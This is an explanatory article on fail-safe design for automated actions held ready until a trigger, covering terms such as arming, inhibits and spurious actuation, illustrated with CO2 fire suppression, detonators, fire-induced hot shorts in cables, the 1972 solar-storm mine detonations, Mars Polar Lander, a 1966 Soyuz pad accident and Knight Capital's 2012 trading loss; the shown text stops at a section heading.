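# Fail-safe design for automated actions that wait for an external trigger

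## Prepared actions, triggers and inhibits

Fail-safe design means building a machine so that a failure in one part leaves it in a condition that does little or no harm. Machines that hold an action ready and carry it out when a signal arrives pose a particular difficulty for this practice. A fuze holds a detonation ready until the shell reaches its target. A lander's computer holds an engine cut-off ready until the legs touch the ground, a broker's system holds a sale ready until a share falls to a set price, and a software agent that runs on an AI model may hold an instruction to pay an invoice when a certain email arrives. Someone decides on each of these actions in advance, and nobody needs to be watching when the signal arrives.

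The signal that starts an automated action, or something close enough to it, can also occur when nobody wants the action, even if nothing has broken. Engineers who work on weapons, process plants and fire protection have all met this problem but use different words for it, so a single set of terms helps. A *prepared action* is one that somebody has specified or authorised in advance and that needs only a trigger to happen. The *trigger* is the event or signal that starts it.

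### One discharge from start to finish

An archive in the basement of a town hall might have a carbon dioxide system that puts out fires by flooding the room with gas. *Fixed Extinguishing Systems*, a guide from OSHA, the US workplace-safety regulator, lists the usual parts: fire detectors, a control panel, alarms, a manual release handle, storage cylinders, pipes and nozzles. *Safety Instrumented Systems* (Lundteigen, 2026) divides automatic safety systems into input elements, a logic solver and final elements. In the archive, a smoke detector is the input element, or *sensor*. The control panel is the logic solver, and it applies a *decision rule*: if the detector's reading reaches 10, sound the alarm, count thirty seconds, then open the cylinders. The cylinder valves are the final element, or *actuator*, the part that does the physical work.

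The pipe between the cylinders and the nozzles also has a lockout valve that a person turns by hand. While it is shut, no gas can reach the room, whatever the panel does. The valve is an *inhibit*, a barrier that somebody or something must remove before the action can happen. An open switch, a pin or a required approval can also be an inhibit. The US Code of Federal Regulations (2014) requires a lockout valve on newer shipboard carbon dioxide systems that protect spaces of more than 6,000 cubic feet (about 170 cubic metres). Such caution is needed because the gas can kill. According to *Carbon Dioxide as a Fire Suppressant*, a report from the US Environmental Protection Agency, these systems are designed to flood a room to a concentration of at least 34 per cent, and people who breathe more than 17 per cent lose consciousness and die within a minute.

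When the installers leave, the cylinders are full, the panel's rule is set and the lockout valve is shut. The discharge is now prepared, but smoke would only set off the alarm and release no gas. At six in the evening the caretaker checks that the room is empty and opens the valve, which arms the system. *Arming* puts a prepared action into the state in which the trigger will start it. At two in the morning a light fitting overheats and the detector's reading passes 10, which is the trigger. The alarm sounds for thirty seconds, then the cylinder valves open and the gas puts out the fire. At eight the caretaker shuts the lockout valve, which disarms the system, and airs the room before anybody goes in. On almost all other nights there is no fire, and the system stays armed until the caretaker disarms it in the morning. The fourteen hours it spends armed are its *exposure time*.

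The thirty-second delay also matters. An OSHA bulletin describes a device that sounded an alarm and set off a carbon dioxide system at the same time in a locked vault, where the gas killed an employee. Investigators found violations of multiple rules, including one that requires the alarm to sound long enough before the discharge for people to get out.

Being armed is a lasting condition, and weapons engineers treat it as something to control in itself. Under *MIL-STD-1901A*, the US military's safety standard for rocket and missile motor ignition, a system is armed once a firing stimulus can ignite the motor. If a movable barrier separates the sensitive first charge from the rest, the system counts as armed once the barrier would let ignition through in at least 0.5 per cent of cases, at 95 per cent confidence. *Enabling* means removing or deactivating any one safety feature that prevents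 arming, so a system with several inhibits may pass through several enabling steps before it is armed. The standard also directs designers to delay arming for as long as operations allow.

Fowler's *Safety and Arming Device Design Principles* (1999), a US Navy report on fuzes, counts accidental arming as a safety failure whether or not anything explodes. By that standard, a caretaker who opens the lockout valve at six o'clock while an archivist is still among the shelves causes a safety failure at that moment, even if there is no smoke all night.

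### Two opposite errors

Lundteigen uses *demand* to mean an event that requires a safety function to respond. For the archive, a demand is a fire. If a fire breaks out and the system releases no gas, that is a *failure on demand*. A *spurious actuation* is a release of gas when there was no need for it. Industry has many other names for this, including "false trip" and "nuisance trip", which Lundteigen and Rausand list in *Spurious Operation and Spurious Trips*.

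Whether an outcome is an error depends on the surroundings as well as on the machine. Fowler counts a fuze as a dud if it received every correct condition for arming and firing and then did nothing, but not if it sensed the wrong conditions after launch and stayed safe, although both leave an unexploded munition on the ground. Similarly, spurious actuation does not require a fault. Lundteigen and Rausand give the example of a flame from welding. A flame detector ought to respond to it, but welding is not the hazard the system was designed for. Such an event is an *incidental trigger*, meaning that it meets the trigger condition, or has the same effect, without being the event the designers had in mind.

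IEC 61508, the general international standard for automatic safety systems, classes spurious operation as a "safe failure", as Lundteigen and Rausand report. The label is reasonable for a plant where the prepared action is a shutdown, since a needless shutdown still leaves the plant stopped. But even there, spurious operation can cause lost production, stress on equipment and hazards while operators restore the system (Lundteigen and Rausand, 2008, *Spurious activation of safety instrumented systems in the oil and gas industry*). The label is wrong for an archive that fills with lethal gas, because a spurious release could kill anyone inside.

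The accident record for carbon dioxide fire suppression systems supports this. *Examining the Risks of Carbon Dioxide as a Fire Suppressant*, a 1998 conference paper by Skaggs, lists 40 incidents since 1975, which killed 56 people and injured 85. Most of those with a known cause were accidental discharges. Skaggs notes in a footnote that these figures exclude people who died in fires because someone deliberately withheld the gas, knowing it would have killed them. Skaggs gives no count of those deaths, so the survey cannot show whether accidental discharge or withholding the gas has killed more people.

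The same path must carry the action on the night of the fire and stay closed on every other night, so a designer cannot assign the two errors to separate devices. Every inhibit on that path must be removed before the action can happen, and one that sticks, or that somebody forgets to remove, causes a failure on demand. For example, if the caretaker goes home without opening the lockout valve, the cylinders cannot discharge when the archive catches fire. Fowler gives figures for the safety and arming device, the part of a munition that keeps the explosive isolated until after launch. It may fail unsafely no more than once in a million opportunities, and it may also have to work on demand with a reliability of up to 0.995, which allows one failure in 200. Fowler says that making such a device safer does not normally make it more reliable, or vice versa.

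In the archive, a more sensitive detector can make missed fires rarer but false discharges more common. Suppose a smouldering fire ruins a shelf of deeds because its smoke never pushed the reading above 8. The town fits a new detector, which reads 10 in smoke that would have read 6 on the old one, and leaves the panel, the rule and the valves unchanged. The next smouldering fire sets off the discharge in time. Dust from a contractor's drill, which would have read 7 on the old detector and done nothing, now sets off the discharge too. Weak fires and thick dust produce overlapping readings, so a detector that catches more of these fires also responds to more of the dust.

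Reducing one kind of error often increases the other, but not always. If only fire produced readings between 6 and 10 in that basement, the new detector would cause no additional false discharges. A detector that responded to some property of smoke that dust lacks might reduce both kinds of error. How much one error grows as the other shrinks depends on how often fires and dust occur, and on whether several detectors must trigger before the system discharges.

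### What "fail-safe" means

*MIL-STD-1901A* defines fail-safe design as a characteristic of an ignition system, or of part of one, "designed to preclude ignition of the propulsion system or hazard to personnel" if its safety features malfunction. Lundteigen gives a general engineering definition, in which fail-safe is a safety device's ability to enter its *safe state* when particular faults occur, such as a loss of power or of a sensor's signal. The safe state is the condition in which the device helps protect what it guards.

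The military definition fixes the safe state in advance, which for a rocket motor is not firing. The general definition leaves the safe state open, and in many plants it is to act. Lundteigen describes a shutdown valve with a compressed spring that closes it when the power fails, so the fault itself causes the prepared action. A rocket motor and a shutdown valve can therefore respond to a dead battery in opposite ways and both be fail-safe. Lundteigen gives release as the safe state for an airbag, but concedes that a release during normal driving can make the driver lose control. In the archive, where the gas is deadly, a dead panel should probably leave the cylinders shut, although that leaves the papers unprotected. Designers have to decide separately how each system should respond to a lost signal.

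Both definitions are about faults, so neither covers the drill dust, which set off a system whose detector, panel and valves were all working. A fail-safe system can still flood a room because of an incidental trigger.

Fail-safe design is also confused with reliability, redundancy and fault tolerance. A *reliable* panel seldom fails, but its reliability does not determine what happens when it does. A *redundant* system has more than one device or program that can perform the same function, such as two smoke detectors. A *fault-tolerant* system keeps performing its function when some of its parts fail. Redundancy does not guarantee fault tolerance. If the panel needs both detectors to agree before it releases the gas, one failed detector can prevent the discharge. That arrangement would still be fail-safe in the military sense, since the gas stays where it is. Unlike a fault-tolerant system,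 a fail-safe device may stop performing its function after a fault, provided that it fails in the less harmful direction.

Lundteigen also uses "fail-safe design" for a collection of measures, including redundancy, long-lived components, self-tests and regular inspection, and notes that even combining them does not guarantee fail-safe operation. The narrower sense is more useful for comparing designs, because a system can have all of these measures and still fail unsafely.

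The safe state determines which kind of error a fail-safe design makes more likely. If the safe state is a shutdown, power cuts and broken wires cause needless shutdowns, which *Spurious activation analysis of safety-instrumented systems* (Jigar, Liu and Lundteigen, 2016) describes as a side effect of fail-safe design. If the safe state is to do nothing, as with a rocket motor, the same faults cause failures on demand instead.

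### Where the category ends

A prepared action spends nearly all its time waiting, whereas a control loop runs continuously. Process plants have both. *Demand Modes and Performance Measures for Reliability*, by Lundteigen and Rausand, describes a control system that keeps production stable all day and a separate safety system that responds if the control system fails or a fire breaks out. Standards class a safety function as "low-demand mode" if it is needed no more than once a year on average, as with airbags, and as "continuous mode" if it keeps a process safe as part of its normal running, as with train signalling. Lundteigen acknowledges that the once-a-year line may be somewhat pragmatic. In practice, a fault in a control loop tends to show up quickly because the output is always in use, while a fault in an airbag can go unnoticed for years unless somebody tests it.

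With a manual command, a person judges the situation at the moment of acting, as when a plant operator sees a leak and turns a valve wheel by hand. The release handle by the archive door is a mixed case, because a person supplies the trigger but the installers decided long before what it would do. Somebody who pulls the handle only to raise the alarm will also release the gas.

A broken device can also release the gas without any trigger, for example when a cylinder valve corrodes through. Lundteigen and Rausand count such internal failures as one source of spurious trips, alongside false demands and faults that the system detects in itself and responds to by going to its safe state. In Skaggs's survey, faulty parts or functions account for only 2 of the 37 incidents with a listed cause. Another 26 happened while people were maintaining the system or working near it, and some of those people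 had hit, stepped on or fallen against a part of it.

A set mousetrap is a household example of a prepared action. The spring stores the action, the bait plate is both sensor and decision rule, and the bar is the actuator. A finger or a falling broom is an incidental trigger. If a mouse licks off the cheese without moving the plate, that is a failure on demand. The usual trap has no inhibit once it is set, so people put it down carefully.

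An ordinary thermostat is not a prepared action, because it turns the heating on and off all day and each switch soon reverses the last. The same thermostat becomes one in an empty holiday house if it is set to start the boiler only when the temperature drops to five degrees, because it may then wait all winter for one cold night.

A calendar reminder is also a prepared action, with the clock as its trigger. Its action is so mild that nobody adds an inhibit, and whoever reads the message still decides what to do. But a reminder for a meeting that somebody cancelled last week will still appear on time, which is a spurious actuation even though the clock, the rule and the screen all worked correctly. If the calendar entry made a payment instead of showing a message, the money would already have been sent.

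## How surroundings and chance events set off an armed system

An incidental trigger is any event that sets off the system other than the one the designers "had in mind", meaning the event that the action is for. The drill dust in the archive was incidental even if the installers knew it could set off the detector. *MIL-STD-1901A* requires designers of rocket motor ignition systems to look for such events in advance, through a hazard analysis that covers normal and abnormal environments, and the things people might do, before and during intentional arming. A stray radio signal that appears in that analysis is foreseen, but it is still an incidental trigger if it ignites the motor.

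Stronger parts or more frequent inspections reduce random component failures, such as a corroded cylinder valve, but they would not have helped with the dust.

A detector may not be able to distinguish a deliberate attack from an accident. Somebody who wants to flood the room could hold a smouldering rag under the detector. Drill dust meets the trigger condition only by chance, but an attacker looks for something that will work. A condition that dust would meet once in a thousand years therefore protects well against accidents but poorly against anyone who knows the condition.

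The trigger condition can also be a mistake. Suppose the town council sets the archive system to discharge whenever the kitchen two floors up catches fire. The kitchen burns, and gas fills a basement where nothing is burning. The council intended a kitchen fire to set off the system, so the trigger is not incidental. A better detector would not have helped, because the system responded correctly to a badly written condition.

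### Energy that bypasses the decision rule

The panel's rule is supposed to determine when the archive's cylinders open, but current in the wire to the valves would open them even if it came from another source.

This matters most where very little energy is enough to trigger the action. An electro-explosive device, such as a detonator or a rocket igniter, contains a thin *bridgewire* that touches a small amount of sensitive explosive. To fire the device, a switch connects the bridgewire to a battery, and the current heats the wire, which ignites the explosive.

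The two metal leads from the switch to the device can act as a radio antenna, so a nearby transmitter can drive an alternating current through them and the bridgewire. This current heats the wire at a rate of I²R, where I is the current and R is the wire's resistance. Because the current is squared, its direction doesn't matter, and an alternating current heats the wire as much as a steady current of the same effective value. If a one-ohm bridgewire ignites its explosive at one watt, either one amp from the battery or an effective one amp from a radar will fire it. The current that the leads pick up depends on the transmitter's power and distance, and on the length of the leads relative to the radio wavelength.

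Radio signals can induce current in the leads beyond the firing switch, even while the switch is open, so a designer can't rely on the switch as an inhibit against all current. A movable barrier between the first charge and the main one would still work, because it lies beyond the point where the energy enters. Because of this hazard, road signs near blasting sites carry requests for drivers to turn off two-way radios.

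Fire in a nuclear plant can send power to the wrong place. A typical control cable for a motor-operated valve holds several insulated conductors side by side. Some are always live, and others become live only when an operator or an automatic system commands the valve to open or close. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) and the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), an industry research body, describe three ways fire can damage such a cable in *Joint Assessment of Cable Damage and Quantification of Effects from Fire (JACQUE-FIRE)* (2014). A conductor can break, which leaves it dead. It can touch earthed metal, which usually blows the fuse. The insulation between two conductors can also fail, so that a live one energises its neighbour, which is called a *hot short*. If the neighbour leads to the valve's motor starter, the motor runs as if an operator had turned the switch.

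A fire at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in 1975 showed that fire-damaged cables could set off equipment, but NRC and EPRI report that the likelihood of this remained in dispute until the early 2000s. The industry ran 18 cable fire tests in 2001. Nowlen and Wyant (2008) reported another 78 small tests and 18 larger open burns for the NRC in *Cable Response to Live Fire (CAROLFIRE)*. Nowlen, Brown and colleagues (2012) then tested direct-current circuits and reported the results in *Test Results (NUREG/CR-7100, Final Report)*.

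NRC's *Electrical Cable Test Results and Analysis During Fire Exposure (ELECTRA-FIRE)* (2013) pools the three programmes. In the alternating-current tests, the experimenters connected each cable to a stand-in for a valve's control circuit. The stand-in had live conductors, a resistor in place of an indicator lamp, and two contactors, heavy switches that would start a real valve's motor in the opening or closing direction. They put cables in the flames, in the plume above, or off to the side in the hot gas, and exposed a few to a radiant heater instead. They counted a spurious operation when fire damage put enough voltage on a contactor's conductor, usually 72 or 80 volts, to switch the contactor on.

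Fire damage to 112 of these circuits gave the analysts usable results. In 45 of them, the fuse blew before any hot short occurred. The other 67 had a hot short, and a contactor operated in 58 of those, or 52 per cent of the 112.

| Exposure | Damaged circuits | Spurious operations | Median duration | Longest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flame | 25 | 17 (68%) | 8 seconds | 32 seconds |
| Plume | 37 | 17 (46%) | 47 seconds | 126 seconds |
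| Hot gas | 45 | 23 (51%) | 79 seconds | 456 seconds |
| Radiant heater | 5 | 1 (20%) | 0.6 seconds | 0.6 seconds |

With so few circuits, the difference between flame and plume could be chance. NRC suggests that the durations differ because flames destroy the insulation so fast that the cable soon blows its fuse, whereas gentler heat leaves more time between the first contact and the final failure. Some durations are the total of several separate contacts on one conductor. Even a short contact can matter, because a motor-operated valve stays where the motor left it when the power stops.

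The 52 per cent figure applies only once a cable has failed, because the analysts left out cables that survived. The chance that a fire will move a valve is therefore lower. EPRI uses one probability that a given fire damages the cable and another that the damage causes a spurious operation. If a fire had a one in ten chance of damaging a particular cable, the chance of a spurious operation would be about one in twenty. The sample is also narrow. All but six of the 112 cables had seven to nine conductors, and all but five lay horizontally, so the figure may not hold for cables that have fewer conductors or run vertically.

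Burnt cables generally short to earth, blow their fuses and go dead eventually, but about half of these circuits sent a false command first.

The direct-current tests undermined a second assumption, that an important cable is protected if it runs alone through a steel conduit, where no live conductor from another cable can touch it. Many direct-current circuits have no connection to earth, so a single short to earth may have no visible effect. In the tests, however, several shorts to earth in different cables connected through the surrounding metal and caused spurious operations. A conduit can complete the circuit in this way, so NRC says that circuits in dedicated conduits may need attention. Some hot shorts in the direct-current tests also lasted more than 20 minutes, which is ample time for a valve to move.

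### A genuine reading from an unrelated cause

In other cases, every component from sensor to actuator works and the reading is accurate, but the designers misunderstood what the reading meant.

In 1972 the US Navy mined the approaches to North Vietnam's main ports in a campaign called Operation Pocket Money. The mines, known as Destructors, lay in shallow coastal water. A steel ship disturbs the Earth's magnetic field as it passes, and a mine exploded if it sensed that kind of change, according to Behind the Black's *Powerful 1972 solar storm detonated ocean mines in Vietnam*. The designers expected such a change to come from a ship.

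On 4 August the crew of a US aircraft near a minefield off Hon La saw 20 to 25 explosions in about 30 seconds. According to The Conversation's *Blasts from the past*, they also saw 25 to 30 patches of mud in the water nearby, which may have marked mines that had already gone off. Smithsonian Magazine's *Did a Huge Solar Storm Detonate Deep Sea Mines* notes that they could see no ships that would explain the explosions.

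The Navy blamed the Sun for the mine explosions. *On the little-known consequences of the 4 August 1972 ultra-fast coronal mass ejecta* (Knipp, Fraser and colleagues, 2018) describes how the Sun threw out a cloud of charged matter that reached the Earth in 14.6 hours, a travel time that researchers still use as a benchmark. The cloud squeezed the Earth's magnetic field, which usually extends about ten Earth radii on the side facing the Sun. Observations that day put its edge within 5.2 Earth radii. The field at the surface also shifted, and a mine on the seabed could not distinguish that shift from the effect of a passing hull.

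The evidence for this is good but circumstantial: the timing, the absence of ships, the number of mines that exploded almost together, and the Navy's own conclusion. Knipp and colleagues say only that the Navy's conclusion is "broadly consistent" with the storm's other effects. The storm could have triggered the mines even though the standard index of magnetic storm strength fell only to −125 nanotesla, a modest figure for a storm with such severe effects elsewhere. The index is an hourly average, and a mine that responds to changes in the field could react to a swing that lasts seconds or minutes and barely affects the average.

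The mines relied on the assumption that only ships would change the magnetic field in that way at that spot. This was probably true on nearly every day of the three months the mines had been in the water. The assumption failed for many mines at once because the storm reached all of them together, whereas a ship passes over one part of a minefield at a time. A second magnetic sensor in each mine would probably not have helped, since both sensors would have registered the same change.

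Live Science's *Massive Solar Storm Detonated Hidden American Bombs During the Vietnam War* reports that the storm also switched on sensors that the US Air Force used to watch for nuclear explosions, and that they falsely suggested a nuclear bomb had gone off. If those sensors had triggered a weapon directly, the false reading would have been far more dangerous than the mines. A much milder example is a voice assistant that activates because television dialogue sounds like its name.

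### An electrical path that nobody planned

Deep Space 2 was a pair of small probes that NASA sent to Mars in 1999 with Mars Polar Lander. SpaceNews reported that investigators attributed the lander's own loss to false landing signals from its unfolding legs. Each probe ran on batteries and had to stay switched off until it separated from the spacecraft at Mars. It was then supposed to switch on, strike the ground and send back data.

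Both Deep Space 2 flight probes switched on by accident during final assembly. NASA's *Inadvertent Powering of the Deep Space 2 Mars Microprobe* (1999) traces this to the mechanical switches, whose design allowed unintended connections to ground at that stage. Someone discovered the problem before the batteries had lost much charge.

JPL's *Mars Polar Lander/Deep Space 2 Loss*, the report of a review board at the NASA laboratory that ran the mission, explains why the probes were so easy to switch on. The power switch used two transistors in a latch, where each transistor keeps the other on. A brief signal turns the latch on, and it stays on after the signal ends, which suits a probe that gets only one chance to start. The board found that the design favoured turning on and did little to prevent turning on by accident. A handling error, a spark of static electricity or radio interference could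 have done it. A design flaw could also have let the circuit switch itself on without any outside trigger if nothing was connected to draw current from it.

Radio signals were a smaller risk than handling. The wires that armed the switch were so weakly connected to the rest of the circuit that they could act as an antenna, but a filter blocked all but the strongest signals. In a preliminary test, the probe's shell cut incoming radio energy by only about 12 decibels, letting through roughly a sixteenth of the power. A well-bonded shell would have cut it by 40 to 60 decibels, letting through a ten-thousandth or less.

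The designers seem to have concentrated on whether the probes would wake at Mars, and in effect assumed that nothing would complete the circuit before then. But the batteries were already in place during assembly, when hands, tools and test equipment were closest to the wiring.

The project took steps to stop it happening again, but could not correct the circuit. Technicians also had no way to check the probes once they were attached to the spacecraft. *MPIAT Summary*, from a team that reviewed NASA's Mars programme, points out that the probes were designed to send no data until after they landed. If one had switched on during the journey, nobody would have known. This spurious actuation would have drained its batteries and caused a failure on demand months later, when the probe failed to wake on arrival.

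Neither probe made contact after the expected landing. The accident in the assembly room certainly happened, but it may have had no connection with the loss of the mission. JPL classed an early switch-on as "plausible but unsupported", meaning the circuit allowed it but no direct evidence pointed to it. The board gave more weight to four other explanations, including that the probes bounced off the surface and that their electronics or batteries broke on impact.

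### Burnt toast and landmines

A kitchen smoke alarm responds to fine particles in the air, and burnt toast produces plenty of them. The alarm is meant to detect house fires, so the toast is an incidental trigger, even though manufacturers know it can set off the alarm.

Whether smoking toast is an incidental trigger for a smoke alarm depends on the alarm's purpose. If the purpose is to warn of a fire that threatens the house, toast smoking in front of an attentive cook is incidental. But if the cook has gone out to the garden and the toaster is under a curtain, the alarm may prevent a house fire. If the purpose is to warn that something is burning, the alarm has responded to a genuine demand even when the cook is watching. The smoke is the same under either purpose, so a designer has to state the purpose separately from the trigger condition. Otherwise anything that sets off the alarm counts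 as what it was for, and no actuation can be called spurious.

A landmine is a harder case. Suppose an army buries a mine that explodes under any weight above ten kilograms, and a farmer steps on it. The farmer's weight meets the specified condition, and every part of the mine works.

If the officer who laid the mine wanted to stop enemy soldiers and believed the villagers had left, the farmer is an incidental trigger. The pressure plate measured weight correctly, but the officer wrongly assumed that only soldiers would walk there. The sea mines were a similar case, but farmers walk through fields far more often than solar storms that large reach the Earth, so the officer had much less excuse for the assumption.

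The officer may instead have wanted to keep everyone off the path, farmers included. In that case the farmer's step set off the mine as the officer intended, and calling the step an incidental trigger would describe a decision as an accident. The manufacturer may have had another purpose, or none beyond selling a device that explodes when somebody steps on it. An investigator could not work out the officer's intention by examining the mine, which would be identical in every case, and would have to find out what orders the officer had and what the officer knew about the village.

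## Latent hazards: old signals and forgotten armed states

A *latent hazard* is a condition that does no harm until a particular event occurs. A landmine, for example, can lie in a field for thirty years after the army that buried it has left and still explode when a plough presses on it. The drill dust and the solar storm set off systems that people had armed on purpose and still wanted armed, whereas a latent hazard is something already in the system that people have forgotten or never knew about.

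This can happen in the archive in two ways. In the first, the caretaker forgets to shut the lockout valve one morning, and the archivists work all day under a system that should no longer be armed. In the second, the valve is shut, but smoke from somebody's lunch sets off the panel at noon. The cylinder valves open, and gas fills the pipe as far as the lockout valve. Somebody silences the alarm and forgets about it. When the caretaker opens the lockout valve at six to arm the system, the gas left over from the noon signal floods the room at once, although the air has been clear all afternoon.

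A latent hazard is more specific than what James Reason, a British psychologist who studied accidents, called *latent conditions*. These are problems in an organisation, such as understaffing, poor training or a schedule that leaves no time for checks. They can contribute to many different accidents, and no particular event sets them off. With a latent hazard, an investigator can point to an open valve, for example, and name the event that would make it deadly. A latent condition such as understaffing might explain why nobody shut the valve.

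In aircraft safety assessment, a *latent failure* is a fault that has already happened without the crew or maintenance staff knowing, such as a backup pump that seized last week. The open lockout valve is not a latent failure, because it has no fault, and it would still be a latent hazard if everybody in the building knew about it. A cylinder that has leaked empty unnoticed is a latent failure, and it is also a latent hazard because the next fire will burn unchecked.

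### A touchdown signal at 1,500 metres

Mars Polar Lander reached Mars on 3 December 1999. Each of its three legs had a magnetic sensor that produced a voltage when the leg touched the ground, and the first sensor to register contact would shut off the descent engines. JPL explains that the engines had to stop within 50 milliseconds of touchdown or the lander might tip over. If the sensor in the first leg to land failed, the sensor in the second would trigger the shutdown. This protected against the engines failing to stop at touchdown, but it also meant that a false signal from any one leg could stop them.

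The software read each sensor every 10 milliseconds and treated two contact readings in a row as a touchdown. It also prevented any touchdown signal from cutting the engines until the radar detected an altitude of 40 metres.

The legs were folded for the journey and sprang open at about 1,500 metres, while the lander still hung from its parachute. The jolt could make a sensor register contact for a few hundredths of a second. The table shows the readings for one leg whose false signal lasted long enough to give two readings.

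| Moment | Sensor now reads | Stored touchdown value | Engine cut-off enabled | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring starts, about 12 minutes before the 40-metre point | No contact | False | No | None |
| Legs spring open | Contact, briefly | True | No | None |
| Legs settle | No contact | True | No | None |
| Radar detects 40 metres | No contact | True | Yes | Engines stop |

The software set the stored value to true after two contact readings, but no code reset it. The value stayed true for about a minute, until the lander reached 40 metres.

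The designers had included a check for bad sensors at that point, but it did not help. When the radar detected an altitude of 40 metres, the software excluded any sensor that was stuck on. By then the legs were still, so the sensor correctly read "no contact" and passed. The check used the sensor's current readings, but the engine command used the stored value. A sensor that was permanently stuck on would have done less harm because the software would have ignored it, as it did when engineers tested that case.

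With its engines off, the lander would have fallen the last 40 metres and hit the ground at 20 to 22 metres per second, or roughly 50 miles an hour.

Whether a leg caused this depended on how long its false signal lasted, and a few milliseconds could change the result. A false signal shorter than 10 milliseconds cannot produce two readings in a row, and one of 20 milliseconds or more always will. For lengths in between, the result depends on when the signal starts relative to the readings. If the start is random, a 12-millisecond signal has a one in five chance of producing two readings in a row, and a 16-millisecond signal has a three in five chance.

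After the loss, engineers twice unfolded the legs of a similar lander, built for a 2001 mission, in a vacuum chamber at Martian temperatures. The false signals lasted 12, 26.5 and 7.3 milliseconds in the first test, and 16, 12 and 25 in the second. According to JPL, the signal from one leg would have stopped the engines in the first test, as would the signals from two legs in the second. Two tests are a small sample, but most of the tests on the lost lander's own legs and on an engineering model had also produced signals long enough to stop the engines.

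JPL's *Report on the Loss of the Mars Polar Lander* (2000) gives early engine shutdown as the probable cause of the loss and expresses "little doubt" about it. But the lander sent no data during its descent, so nobody knows how long the signals lasted that day or whether the lander was still working when it reached 40 metres. The board could not rule out other failures. It based its conclusion on the ground tests and on the software, which would certainly have stopped the engines if it had received a long enough signal.

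Under the system requirements, the software had to start reading the sensors before the lander entered the atmosphere, to keep the load on the processor constant, but it was not to use the data until the last few metres. The document that the programmers worked from included only the instruction to start early.

There were several chances to find the mistake. A leg test on 16 June 1997 produced the false signals, but two weeks later the team reviewed the touchdown code without the engineer responsible for the sensors. In June 1998 technicians unfolded the legs with the flight software running. This test might have exposed the error, but the sensors were wired incorrectly because of a mistake in a drawing. The technicians corrected the wiring and pushed on the footpads to confirm that the sensors worked, but didn't unfold the legs again. Shortly before the landing, a team of JPL experts listed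 a premature touchdown signal among the possible failures, but concluded from the contractor's description of the software that it could not happen.

An engineer testing the 2001 lander found the error by chance. The engineer pressed the touchdown simulation button too early, let go of it, and was surprised when the engines shut down anyway. The fix was one line of code that sets the stored value to false each time before the software checks the latest readings. NASA later added the case to its database of lessons learned.

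### An escape rocket on an abandoned launch

On 14 December 1966, Soviet engineers tried to launch an uncrewed Soyuz spacecraft from Baikonur. According to RussianSpaceWeb's *From bad to worse*, the launcher began to ignite, but a diagnostic system detected a problem in one of the boosters and the automatic sequence stopped the launch. The launch team switched off most of the rocket's systems and went back to the pad to make it safe. Vasily Mishin, who led the project, recalled coming close enough to touch the frost on the rocket.

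An escape system at the top of the launcher could pull the capsule away if the launcher failed. It still had power because its designers wanted it to save a crew on the pad as well as in flight. One of its triggers used spinning gyroscopes in the launcher, which kept a fixed direction in space. If the launcher turned too far from that direction, sensors would fire the escape rocket.

The gyroscopes had lost power but could keep spinning for up to 40 minutes. They kept their direction relative to the stars, while the rocket, standing still on the launch pad, turned with the Earth. The angle between the gyroscopes and the rocket therefore grew steadily. About 27 minutes after the abort, the angle passed the limit and the escape system fired.

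On this account, no part of the escape system was broken. The designers intended its sensors to detect a rocket veering off course, but the sensors also detected the Earth's rotation, which triggered the system.

Boris Chertok, a senior engineer on the project, credited this explanation to a gyroscope expert named Nikolai Khlybov. Nikolai Kamanin, the head of cosmonaut training, recorded another theory, that one of the service arms rising around the rocket had tipped it more than seven degrees from vertical. RussianSpaceWeb considers that unlikely, but Astronautix's *Soyuz* leaves both possibilities open.

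A rough calculation supports the gyroscope explanation. The Earth turns through seven degrees in about 28 minutes, close to the reported 27. This assumes that the gyroscopes had the same seven-degree limit and that their spin axis was at right angles to the Earth's, since any other angle would have made the drift slower. The match would also be weak evidence if somebody had calculated the 27 minutes from the theory instead of timing it. But a seven-degree lean would have moved the top of such a tall rocket by several metres, and people nearby would probably have noticed.

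The capsule was empty, so the escape system had nobody to save once the launch had stopped. If the team had disarmed it before returning to the pad, neither possible cause, the Earth's rotation or a service arm, could have set it off.

When the system fired, 32 explosive charges split the spacecraft to free the capsule. The charges ignited coolant from the severed pipes, and pumps kept feeding the fire, which spread to the spacecraft's fuel and then to the launcher. About two minutes passed before the larger explosions, and most people got away. Major Leonid Korostylev suffocated in a space under the pad. Two conscripts sent to check the tunnels died the next day. RussianSpaceWeb reports three deaths, while Astronautix reports at least one.

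Three days earlier, a test of the escape system had cut the same coolant pipes and started a smaller fire. With a launch deadline approaching, the engineers did not investigate further, partly because they thought the system was very unlikely to fire on the pad. That may have been true in a normal launch, where the rocket leaves the pad soon after the gyroscopes start, but they seem not to have considered a launch that stopped before liftoff.

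### A reused flag at Knight Capital

Knight Capital was a US broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. On 1 August 2012 it lost more than $460 million because of software it had stopped using nine years earlier. These details come from the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the stock market regulator. Knight agreed to pay $12 million to settle the case (SEC, 2013) and neither admitted nor denied the findings, so no court tested them.

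Knight's order router took a customer's "parent" order and sent smaller "child" orders to the exchanges until it had bought or sold the full amount. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) traces the loss to an old function in the router called Power Peg. A *flag*, a yes-or-no value attached to each order, switched Power Peg on, and a counter switched it off when the parent order was complete.

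Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its servers. In 2005 its programmers moved the counter to another part of the router, and from then on Power Peg could still start but could not stop. They did not test whether it worked after the move.

In July 2012 Knight wrote new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme for small investors' orders. The code was meant to replace Power Peg and used the same flag. A technician failed to copy it to one of the router's eight servers, and nobody checked. On that server, setting the flag to "yes" still started Power Peg.

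| Period | Could Power Peg stop itself? | Did orders arrive with the flag set to "yes"? |
|---|---|---|
| Until 2003 | Yes | Yes, to use Power Peg |
| 2003 to 2005 | Yes | No |
| 2005 to July 2012 | No | No |
| 1 August 2012, eighth server | No | Yes, for the new programme |

The missing counter did no harm for seven years because nobody set the flag. Under the new programme, daily orders then routinely had the flag set to "yes".

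While processing 212 parent orders that morning, the eighth server sent millions of child orders, which led to more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks over about 45 minutes, or roughly 1,500 a second. Knight unintentionally accumulated $3.5 billion of shares and sold another $3.15 billion. Its final loss averaged about $10 million a minute.

Starting at 8:01 that morning, before the market opened at 9:30, an internal system sent Knight staff 97 emails that named the router and an error described as "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed the emails as alerts, and staff generally did not read them.

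While trying to stop the orders, staff removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working, and more incoming orders then started Power Peg on those servers too. Going back to an earlier version is a common response to trouble with new software, but it made this problem worse because the earlier version contained the hazard.

### How exposure time changes the risk

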